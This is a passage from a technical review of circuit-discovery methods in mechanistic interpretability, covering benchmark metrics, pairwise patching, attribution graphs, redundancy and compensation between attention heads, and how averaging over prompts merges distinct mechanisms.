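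All of these methods did better than random scores, which gave a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 and 0.72 on Qwen-2.5. Optimised selection did not keep its advantage on every task. For multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1-8B, its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG.

The CPR scores above 1 come from circuits with a larger logit difference than the full model. Some components push against the right answer, so leaving them out can raise the logit difference above the full model's. CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2.43 have a CMD of at least about 1.43. The CPR of 2.43 and the CMD of 0.03 in the last row must therefore belong to different circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues deliberately chose edges differently for the two metrics. For CPR, they favoured edges with consistently positive scores. For CMD, they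 took a fixed share of the top positive edges and filled the remaining places by absolute score. The same model and task can thus yield different edges depending on whether the researcher wants to strengthen the behaviour or reproduce it.

The gap between the two summaries has since widened. In September 2026 Matryoshka attribution was first on the MIB leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. By the same arithmetic, its circuits have an average CMD of at least about 4.6. Much of this is because Arora and colleagues trained the scores for MIB to maximise the logit difference, an objective that still rewards increases beyond the full model's value.

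In a further comparison in October, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tested its method, JuntaLearner, against Matryoshka attribution on circuits made of whole components. JuntaLearner also learns which components to select, but it does so by patching the selected set and looking for the largest loss of behaviour. Across MIB's twelve model-task combinations, JuntaLearner's average CMD was about 0.24, against about 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution still had the higher CPR, and its faithfulness rose earlier as circuits grew.

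Improved gradient scores still work well for reproducing the model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the non-linear parts of the model. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. A claim that any method is the best on MIB means little unless it names the summary metric used.

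### Patching components in pairs

We can also patch two components at once and derive an edge from the joint effect. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, do this by denoising. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, each node is the state of the residual stream at one layer and token position, and the metric is the logit of the target token. Let E(u) be the rise in the metric from restoring the clean signal at node *u*, and E(u,v) the rise from restoring *u* and a later node *v* together. The weight of the edge is

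w(u → v) = average over prompts of [ E(u,v) − E(u) ]

The formula measures how much restoring *v* adds once *u* is already restored, which includes any effect *v* has of its own. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri interpret a large positive weight as evidence that *v* mediates part of the effect of *u*, but *v*'s own effect could also produce one.

The toy network from the previous section, in which A feeds both B and the output, illustrates the problem. We run it on x = 1, where the output is 1, and restore signals from x = 3. Restoring A makes B recompute to 4, and the output rises to 7. Restoring B as well changes nothing, so the weight is 0, even though most of A's effect goes through B.

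Now suppose B takes x directly as input, so A and B are not connected. Restoring A raises the output to 3, and restoring B as well raises it to 7. The weight is 4, which is entirely B's own effect.

| | E(A) | E(B) | E(A,B) | Weight w | E(A,B) − E(A) − E(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B reads A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| B reads x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The weight is zero where B carries two-thirds of A's effect and large where B carries none of it. In general,

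w(u → v) = E(v) + [ E(u,v) − E(u) − E(v) ]

so a node with a large effect of its own tends to have heavy edges from every earlier node. The bracketed term, the interaction, corrects for this. In the toy network it is −4 when B reads A, which matches the size of the edge's effect, and 0 when the two are unconnected. It can still mislead in other networks. If the output multiplies two unconnected signals, and both go from 0 to 1, restoring either one does nothing and restoring both adds 1. The interaction is then 1, but no edge exists between them.

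Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri did not build a complete graph this way because 120 nodes give 7,140 pairs to patch on every prompt. Most of their graphs instead weight each edge by the correlation between E(u) and E(v) across prompts, which takes less compute, and keep the five strongest outgoing edges of each node. Such an edge means the effects of the two nodes rise and fall together on those prompts. This could happen without either node affecting the other, for example if both carry the same name.

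They then checked some of the edges with paired patching on prompts held out from the selection. For the 50 edges with the highest correlations, the first node's average influence on the second's activation was 0.373, compared with 0.122 for 50 random pairs. Correlation was therefore a useful filter for finding pairs in which one node affects the other.

The evidence about effects on the output was weaker. They measured these effects with E(u,v) − E(v), which they also call mediation. In the toy network where B reads A, this equals 2, the part of A's effect that bypasses B. Subtracting it from E(A) gives 4, the part that goes through B. Their averages ranged from 0.018 for the top correlations to 0.112 for low-ranked pairs, with wide variation within most groups, so they don't establish that the selected edges mediate effects on the output.

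Any weight computed from these joint effects depends on the corruption, the target-token metric and the direction of patching, since restoring signals and removing them can give different results.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP blocks often do many unrelated things, so some researchers build graphs from learned features instead. They train a transcoder, a wide network that reproduces the output of an MLP block from its input while using only a few of its units at a time. Each unit is a feature that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs built from such features in 2025.

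The graph describes one prompt. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its internal signals.
2. Replace each MLP block with its transcoder, plus an error term that makes up the difference between the two outputs.
3. Hold the attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their stored values. Between the features, the model is now linear.
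4. Start from an output logit or a feature of interest and use a backward pass to compute the contribution of every earlier feature, error term and input.
5. Repeat this for the contributing features, then remove the weakest nodes and edges.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the weight of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* as

A(s → t) = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

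The virtual weight is the product of the direction in which *s* writes, the fixed linear route through the model, and the direction that *t* reads. With the constant terms included, the contributions add up exactly to the pre-activation of *t*, which is its value before the non-linear step that sets negative values to zero.

In an attribution graph, the weight of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is the amount *s* contributed to the input of *t* on one prompt, in the linearised model. The input class is that single prompt, and the metric is the pre-activation of *t*. The implied intervention is setting *s* to zero while the other features and the attention weights stay fixed. The edge does not measure the effect of *s* on the original model's output.

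*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because its error terms are specific to that input. The linear description can also fail on the same prompt once we change a feature. In the toy network at a = 3, setting a to 0 lowers B's pre-activation, a − 1, by 3, which is exactly A's contribution. But B's output stops falling once a reaches 1, which is also why EAP overestimated this edge.

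The final pruning step also discards information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the total influence and enough edges to cover 98%. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, use the same cut-offs on FLUX.1, an image generator, and report how much their graphs leave unexplained. For features in the image-processing part of the model, the graphs attributed 46% of the target's pre-activation (excluding constant terms) to earlier features, 30% to error terms and 12% to the model's inputs. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. For features in the text-processing part, earlier features accounted for 84%.

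### Checking attribution graphs by perturbation

Because the weights are approximate, researchers check them by changing features and rerunning the model. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this for graphs of whole conversations, in which an edge connects features of different turns. The study took the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, perturbed the source feature throughout its turn, and correlated predicted and observed effects over 300 held-out conversations.

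It reports substantial agreement for all three kinds of feature it tested. Features defined on single tokens had the highest rank correlation, while nested features had the highest linear correlation. The predicted sign was right for at least 95% of the edges in every graph, which is good evidence that the strongest edges have the right sign. This evidence doesn't cover weaker edges or important ones the approximation missed, since the study selected edges by predicted weight.

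Other checks change groups of features and measure the effect on the model's output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, letting attention change in response. When they grouped features by the concepts they respond to, the answer switched to the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of places. The rate was 4.2% when they chose features only by their influence in the attribution graph, and 0.7% when they chose features at random.

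The concept groups had an advantage in this comparison because Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair. The difference is still very large, which suggests that a node's influence within the graph poorly predicts the effect of changing it.

Mazur and colleagues found a more modest benefit. FLUX.1 tends to draw some objects in red whatever colour the prompt asks for, so they suppressed its feature for red along with three others, which they chose in different ways. When they chose the three from the attribution graph, 82.1% of images had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% when they chose features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one. This difference was not statistically significant. However, suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

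These interventions multiplied the features by −80, far from the point at which the graph linearised the model. They show that the chosen features matter, but they don't test whether the edges have the right weights. Yang and colleagues ran their perturbations in the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the original model might respond differently.

### Testing a whole graph

We can test a circuit found by any method for faithfulness, as described earlier, by corrupting every edge outside it. For example, suppose a circuit for the toy network contains the route through B but not the direct edge from A to the output. When x = 3 and the corrupted signals come from x = 1, B still returns 4, but the output receives 1 directly from A. The result is 5, compared with 7 for the full network and 1 for the corrupted run, so the faithfulness is (5 − 1) / (7 − 1), or about 0.67.

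This test shows whether the chosen edges are enough when all the others are removed at once, which separate edge measurements do not show. But even within the scope of the test, a high score leaves the individual edges uncertain.

One reason is that adding an edge with no effect to a good circuit doesn't change its score, and the full graph always scores 1. Comparing circuits of different sizes favors methods that leave such edges out, but it doesn't identify which edges in a given circuit are useless.

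Errors can also cancel, so a circuit that leaves out one edge that adds 1 to the output and another that subtracts 1 can still score perfectly. Errors can cancel across prompts too. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, the corrupted runs give 0, and the circuit gives 6 and 2. The circuit's average is also 4, so its faithfulness is 1 although it is wrong on both prompts. Averaging the absolute error on each prompt would expose this.

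Mueller and colleagues compared methods on a model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check the edges directly. They measured how well each method ranked true edges above false ones, with 0.5 as chance level. EAP-IG, the best method overall on faithfulness, scored 0.71, while plain EAP with averages as replacements scored 0.78. In GPT-2 small, the version with averages produced much less faithful circuits, with a CMD of 0.28 against 0.03. Exact patching had the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2 small but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 for random scores. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but it gives little reason to treat faithfulness as a measure of whether the edges are right.

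Ablating everything outside the circuit also doesn't show whether the intact model depends on the circuit. To test that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone. They call the resulting loss of performance "kill", and scale it so that 1 equals the loss from patching every candidate component. Across fifteen model-task combinations, Matryoshka attribution beat JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in eight, but JuntaLearner did better on kill in twelve. Each method did relatively well on the test that resembled its training objective.

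A large loss can still come from damage to components that many tasks use. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage that patching the circuit does to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from signed EAP-IG scores matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but after the subtraction their scores were negative on three, meaning that patching the circuit damaged other tasks more, on average, than its own.

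One direct way to test a claim about a single edge is to put the corrupted signal on that edge in the finished circuit and measure faithfulness again, preferably on new prompts. For the 68 edges that ACDC kept in the year-completion task, this takes only 68 extra runs per prompt pair, compared with about 32,000 for the full graph. If faithfulness changes, the edge has a measured effect in that circuit under those conditions. Otherwise, the edge may be useless, or another edge may have the same effect.

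## Why can edges measured one at a time fail to add up?

Testing edges one at a time can't distinguish a useless edge from one whose effect another edge duplicates. It can also mislead when a later component compensates for the intervention, or when both edges in a chain matter but the component at the start has no net effect on the output.

### Redundancy

Suppose a component receives two signals, a and b, and outputs y = max(a, b). Both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising either edge alone leaves y at 1, so each edge has an effect of zero and a search that noises single edges would leave both out of the graph, even though noising both takes y to 0. Denoising either edge alone raises y from 0 to 1, so a search that denoises single edges would include both, with effects that add up to 2 when the true total is 1.

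Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the maximum as an OR gate, since either signal alone is enough. It compares this with an AND gate, which needs both signals, and an ADDER, which sums them.

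| Gate | Clean y | One signal noised | Both noised | One signal denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER: a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising single edges finds both edges of the AND gate and neither edge of the OR gate. Denoising does the opposite, and both methods find the edges of the ADDER.

Search methods differ in how many of the hidden gate's edges they recover. Chen and colleagues built the three gates into a one-layer model with two heads. With noising, EAP found neither edge of the OR gate, because it scores each edge with the other one intact. ACDC found only one edge, and which one depended on the order in which it tested them. A learned mask also kept only one, and which one depended on the mask's starting values. With denoising, all three methods missed edges of the AND gate in the same way.

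Chen and colleagues use this to sort edges by type. They run a search once with noising and once with denoising, keeping about the same number of edges each time. They call edges that appear only in the noising graph AND edges, those that appear only in the denoising graph OR edges, and those that appear in both ADDER edges.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with IOI, year completion and a grammatical agreement task. Graphs that combined both directions were about as faithful as noising graphs of the same size. But removing a combined graph from the model damaged the behaviour more than removing a noising graph did, which suggests that the combined graph contained more of the redundant routes. The combined graphs also varied less between random seeds. With learned masks of 5,000 edges on IOI, two noising graphs differed on average by about 510 more edges than two combined graphs.

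The edge types also fit what researchers already believed about the IOI heads. AND edges into a component mostly came from heads with different functions, while OR edges almost always came from heads with the same function.

Chen and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is weak evidence, since an edge only gets the OR label if the noising search left it out. The labels also depend on the cut-offs. If the noising graph is much larger than the denoising graph, many ADDER edges are labelled AND.

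### Do real components behave like gates?

Real components mostly fall somewhere between the three types. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that for any component

loss from noising = gain from denoising + interaction

where the interaction is

m(clean) − m(noised) − m(denoised) + m(corrupted)

In the table above, the interaction for one signal is −1 in the OR gate, +1 in the AND gate and 0 in the ADDER.

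They measured these quantities for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, using three random names as the corruption. Denoising the name mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Its interaction of −2.28 makes it resemble part of an OR gate, although neither effect is zero. The heads that detect the repeated name looked more like parts of an AND gate. Noising them lowered the logit difference, but denoising them one at a time barely changed it.

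Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which push the output towards the wrong name, don't fit the scheme. Their interactions are positive, as in an AND gate, but denoising them makes the model worse at the task.

An edge's type also depends on the corruption. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. With three random names, the correlation was 0.51. An edge could therefore count as ADDER under one corruption and AND under another, so the label, like the effect, needs to be stated with its inputs, metric and intervention.

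Interactions shrink when the clean and corrupted signals are close together, and vanish when everything downstream is linear between them. They are rare in the small transformers that researchers compile from known programs to test circuit methods. Of 129 such programs, 99 had essentially no interactions, so a method can do well on these models without handling redundancy.

In GPT-2 small, interactions between groups of heads are large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the other 118 heads, and then all 144:

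| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The separate falls add up to 6.19, but ablating everything did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when it is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so measuring their effect in only one of these conditions doesn't describe what they do.

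Joint effects were also usually smaller than the sum of the single effects in a model of single-cell biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations of eight sets of three features, with 5,000 measured effects on other features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper interprets this as redundancy. However, ablating both inputs of an OR gate does more damage than the single ablations added together, so this result looks more like AND gates or features arranged in a chain.

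### Compensation

In the OR example, the second signal stays the same when we corrupt the first. In other cases a later component changes its output. Suppose A outputs a = 1, B reads A and outputs b = 0.8 × (1 − a), and y = a + b. In the intact network b = 0 and y = 1. If we ablate by setting signals to zero:

- ablating A makes b rise to 0.8, so y falls by only 0.2
- ablating B changes nothing
- ablating both lowers y by 1

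Ablating A and B one at a time makes A look minor and B useless. Measuring edges helps with A, since the direct edge from A to the output has an effect of −1, but the edge from B to the output still has an effect of zero.

Wang and colleagues found this behaviour in the IOI circuit in 2022. When they ablated the name movers, other heads made up for much of the loss. They called eight of these heads backup name movers. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of this self-repair to layer normalisation and part to neurons that normally counteract an earlier head. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

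*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the IOI backup heads again. The first three rows show how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Three name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight named backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the combined gain. The other heads gained mainly because they stopped pushing against the right answer. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Normalisation explains little of the backups' response, since about 80% of the growth in their effect remained when the team froze the scaling.

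A backup may respond to earlier units in the same way before and after an ablation, rather than switching on because of it. In the toy network, b depends on a in the same way throughout, and halving a would give b = 0.4. Ahmad and colleagues looked for this pattern in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually moved these neurons from their clean values to the values for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later units, mostly single neurons.

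For 68 units, the contribution followed a straight line, and for 52 of these it rose as the original signal fell. These 52 units had been opposing the signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removed the opposition. This is good evidence for one task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth rather than a random sample. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with the same opposing slope.

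Heads called "backup" do not all respond to ablation in the same way. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating the name movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task to helping it. Three other documented backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated.

The direct edges from ablated heads to their backups can't alone account for the compensation measured in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which tested heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. After a full ablation of these heads, the backup heads contributed more on average. Cutting only the direct input from these heads to the backups barely changed the backups' contribution or slightly reduced it.

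### Broken chains

Suppose b = a and y = b − a. On the clean input, a = 1, so b = 1 and y = 0. On the corrupted input, a, b and y are all 0.

- Patching the edge from A to B makes b = 0, so y = −1.
- Patching the edge from B to the output also gives y = −1.
- Patching the edge from A to the output gives y = 1.
- Patching the whole of A gives y = 0, the same as before.

Each edge in the chain from A through B to the output y has an effect, but changing A never changes y because the direct edge from A to y cancels the chain's effect. A reader who saw only the chain would wrongly conclude that A affects y.

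Mueller makes the same point with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would have survived without the boulder too, so counterfactual dependence, as philosophers call it, is not transitive.

Even without cancellation, A can affect B and B can affect Y when setting A to zero has no effect on Y. Let b = a + 4 and y = min(b, 1), with a = 1. Setting b to zero lowers y from 1 to 0, so B affects Y. Setting a to zero lowers b from 5 to 4, so A affects B, but y stays at 1 because b is still above 1.

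Mueller takes from Joseph Halpern two conditions that together make chaining valid:

1. For every value B can take, some value of A produces it.
2. B lies on every path from A to the output.

The first condition rules out the example with the minimum, and the second rules out the subtraction. Even when both hold, they guarantee only that *some* change in A affects the output, so the particular change made in an experiment might have no effect.

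Halpern also gives conditions on particular values. One value of A must fix B by itself, and that value of B must fix the output by itself. A second value of A, together with the value of B it produces, must give a different output.

Single heads rarely meet either set of conditions. Head 9.9 reads the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 108 earlier heads and 9 earlier MLP blocks, so no single one determines its output. The residual stream also carries each of these outputs past head 9.9 to every later component. The full residual stream between two layers lies on every path, but it mixes so much information that a graph with the stream as a node would explain little.

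Mueller therefore recommends treating each edge as a claim about its two endpoints only. A component with no net effect on the output can still be worth keeping because it can explain how a later one works, as Mueller found for a feature that continues number sequences.

### What has to be measured together?

To show that A affects the output *through B*, a researcher has to patch that whole path while leaving A's other routes alone, which gives an effect of −1 in the subtraction example. Showing A's *overall* effect requires patching all of A, which gives 0. Either test takes only a few runs per prompt pair, so checking the main chains in a finished graph takes little compute.

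Redundancy is harder because the researcher may not know which edges to patch together. ACDC's 68-edge graph for the year-completion task has 2,278 pairs of edges, few enough to test, but the full graph of GPT-2 small has about 528 million. Testing every pair can still miss redundancy. If y = max(a, b, c) and all three signals are 1, noising any two doesn't change y. Testing every subset of 68 edges would take about 3 × 10²⁰ runs per prompt pair.

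Denoising can narrow the search, because edges that have an effect when denoised but not when noised are good candidates for an OR gate. A researcher can then take the candidates that enter the same component and noise them in combination. This finds redundancy between signals that are both active, but it can miss backups that respond only after an ablation.

For these, Gong and colleagues start from a set of components known to matter. They ablate each remaining component twice, once with the known set intact and once with it ablated, and look for components whose effect is larger when the known set is ablated. The change in a component's effect includes its interactions with every combination of members of the known set, so the combinations don't need separate tests. For GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the known set, this takes 284 runs per prompt.

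The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. But only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. A simpler method, which ranked heads by how strongly the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers in the intact model, reached 93%. However, ablating the heads it chose had effects less similar to those of ablating the documented backups. Gong and colleagues' method also depends on which set of heads is ablated to begin with. Starting with other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered its score to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

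Another option is to hold later components at their clean values so that they can't compensate. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that under ordinary noising, the IOI backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When they averaged over different sets of fixed components, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But fixing every eligible component made the circuits worse on all three of their measures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so holding components fixed doesn't always help.

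The JuntaLearner method avoids listing combinations by learning which sets to patch, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than separate patching.

Joint tests can still fail to show which edges are correct. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about a toy network, tests subcircuits by noising and denoising both the subcircuit and everything outside it. Several subcircuits scored perfectly when the test patched only the subcircuit. Patching everything outside the subcircuit singled out one set of components, but that set scored the same whichever edges were drawn between them.

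Joint measurement also doesn't always improve the choice of circuit by much. Across fifteen model-task combinations, JuntaLearner's default settings scored 0.65 for the damage done by removing the circuit and 0.59 for faithfulness. Ranking heads by their individual signed noising effects scored 0.64 and 0.59. Measuring heads one at a time may therefore be good enough for selecting a circuit, even though it badly underestimates particular heads such as 9.9.

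## Which inputs does a measured edge hold for?

A measured edge holds, on average, for the inputs that researchers averaged over. We can infer little from that average about any one input, as four made-up edges show.

| Effect on the metric | Average | Average size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 on every input | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| −4 on half the inputs, 0 on the rest | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| −4 on half, +4 on the rest | 0 | 4 | 4 |
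| −20 on one input in 100, 0 on the rest | −0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

The first two edges have the same average effect, although one matters on every input and the other on only half of them. The third has a large effect on every input, but the positive and negative effects cancel in the average. Averaging the sizes of the effects, as Kramár and colleagues do, prevents this cancellation but doesn't distinguish the first two edges. The fourth would fall below most cut-offs, even though it may be the most important edge in the model on one input in 100. A histogram of the effects would distinguish all four, and it needs no extra runs if the researchers save each input's effect before averaging.

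### Circuits from mixed data

Averaging can also merge whole circuits. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed pairs of tasks that a model solves in different ways. One pair was addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model has to recall what each box holds. For example, after being told that there is medicine in box D and a rose in box C, it has to complete "Box D contains the". The researchers scored the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5%, and measured faithfulness on held-out prompts from each task.

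| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one and 2% in neither. It mostly combines two separate circuits, but a reader who saw only its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

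The mixture of prompts doesn't have to be even. On GPT-2 small, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the corrupted run. When 30% of the prompts came from IOI, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the circuit made for IOI.

Mixing doesn't always work this way. With plain EAP, the circuit from the same mixture of arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues found the original pattern in seven of the nine combinations of model and task pair they tested with EAP. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore compatible with one mechanism or several.

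### Do variants of one task share a circuit?

A dataset for a single task can also be a mixture of different kinds of input. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, such as IOI with three names, or with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of real names. They compared variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs over three models. For each pair, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit from the other variant scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise from resampling the test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points.

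Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7 pairs. Four of those seven were IOI pairs, and three of these compared real names with letters, one in each model. The other three were entity-binding pairs with questions about different positions in a list of eight boxes. Both circuits transferred in all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants. Circuits from three wordings of an addition question scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on one another's prompts, so changing the wording doesn't always matter.

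In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit's score depended heavily on which box the prompt asked about. The circuit found from prompts about the first box scored 0.80 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box. The eighth-box circuit scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 1.22 on prompts about the first box. The paper's main text describes the first-box circuit's result as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but the full results give 0.80 as that circuit's score on its own prompts.

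The score of 1.22 counts as a successful transfer because the test penalises only scores that are too low. Some overshoots are much larger. A circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit found on lists of two scored 1.11 there. A test that penalised distance from 1 in either direction would count some of these transfers as failures.

One-way transfer is also hard to interpret because, as Rai and colleagues point out, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap. Circuit overlap doesn't distinguish these cases. The median Jaccard index was 0.55 for one-way pairs, 0.54 for two-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, while circuits from two halves of the same variant's data scored 0.58. The seven pairs that failed both ways are therefore much better evidence of separate mechanisms than the 86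 one-way pairs.

Even then, the ablation may be the cause of a failure. In an earlier study of GPT-2 small, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added the sentence "Mary was happy" to the IOI prompt, between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now repeat, so a procedure that drops the repeated name should fail. The model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but Wang and colleagues' circuit still gave 2.72. The circuit's faithfulness, here its logit difference divided by the model's, rose from 0.90 to 1.29. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, faithfulness reached 2.59.

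The circuit did too well on the new prompts because its heads that detect repeats could not detect that "Mary" repeated too. On the original prompts, only the second "John" mattered to these heads, so the circuit kept that token's route into them and replaced the others with averages. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of edges shared, plus edges from the extra tokens. The original prompts contain only one "Mary", so experiments on them could not have measured the effect of an edge from a second one.

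### Templates and prompt families

Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written with several templates, instead of averaging across prompts. For GPT-2 small's choice between singular and plural verbs, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group, but there was almost no overlap between groups. Circuits also varied with the template for IOI and year completion, and in another small model, Pythia-160M.

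*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also traces one prompt at a time, but its edges show what makes a head attend to a particular token. Each edge is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction the head is sensitive to. The method removes these parts, strongest first, until the metric, the head's attention weight on the token, falls below a threshold. It needs no corrupted prompt.

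The study traced circuits for IOI prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the indirect object or the subject came first, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. The best way to group the inputs can therefore differ between models.

GPT-2's name mover head 9.9 relies on different signals in the two families of prompts. When the right name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that an automatic labelling method describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right name comes first, this cue isn't available, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated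 structure. A graph with one arrow per pair of components could include head 9.9 in both cases without showing this difference. The labels are only suggestive, since a language model wrote and judged them.

Rai and colleagues' results on GPT-2 small support the split by name order in one direction. On prompts with the subject first, the circuit found on prompts with the indirect object first scored 0.52, well below the 0.85 of the circuit found on subject-first prompts. On prompts with the indirect object first, the subject-first circuit scored 0.55, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found on those prompts.

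*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* summarises a family of prompts with the circuit that has the smallest average distance to the others. The method found this circuit on a single prompt, so opposite signs can't cancel across prompts and two mechanisms can't merge. However, the circuit may include quirks of that prompt or omit edges that other prompts in the family need.

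### Token positions

Most automatic methods also add up an edge's effects over all the tokens in a prompt. An edge with an effect of −5 at one token and +5 at another then scores zero. An edge with an effect of −0.5 at each of 12 tokens scores −6, so it ranks above an edge with an effect of −5 at the one token that matters.

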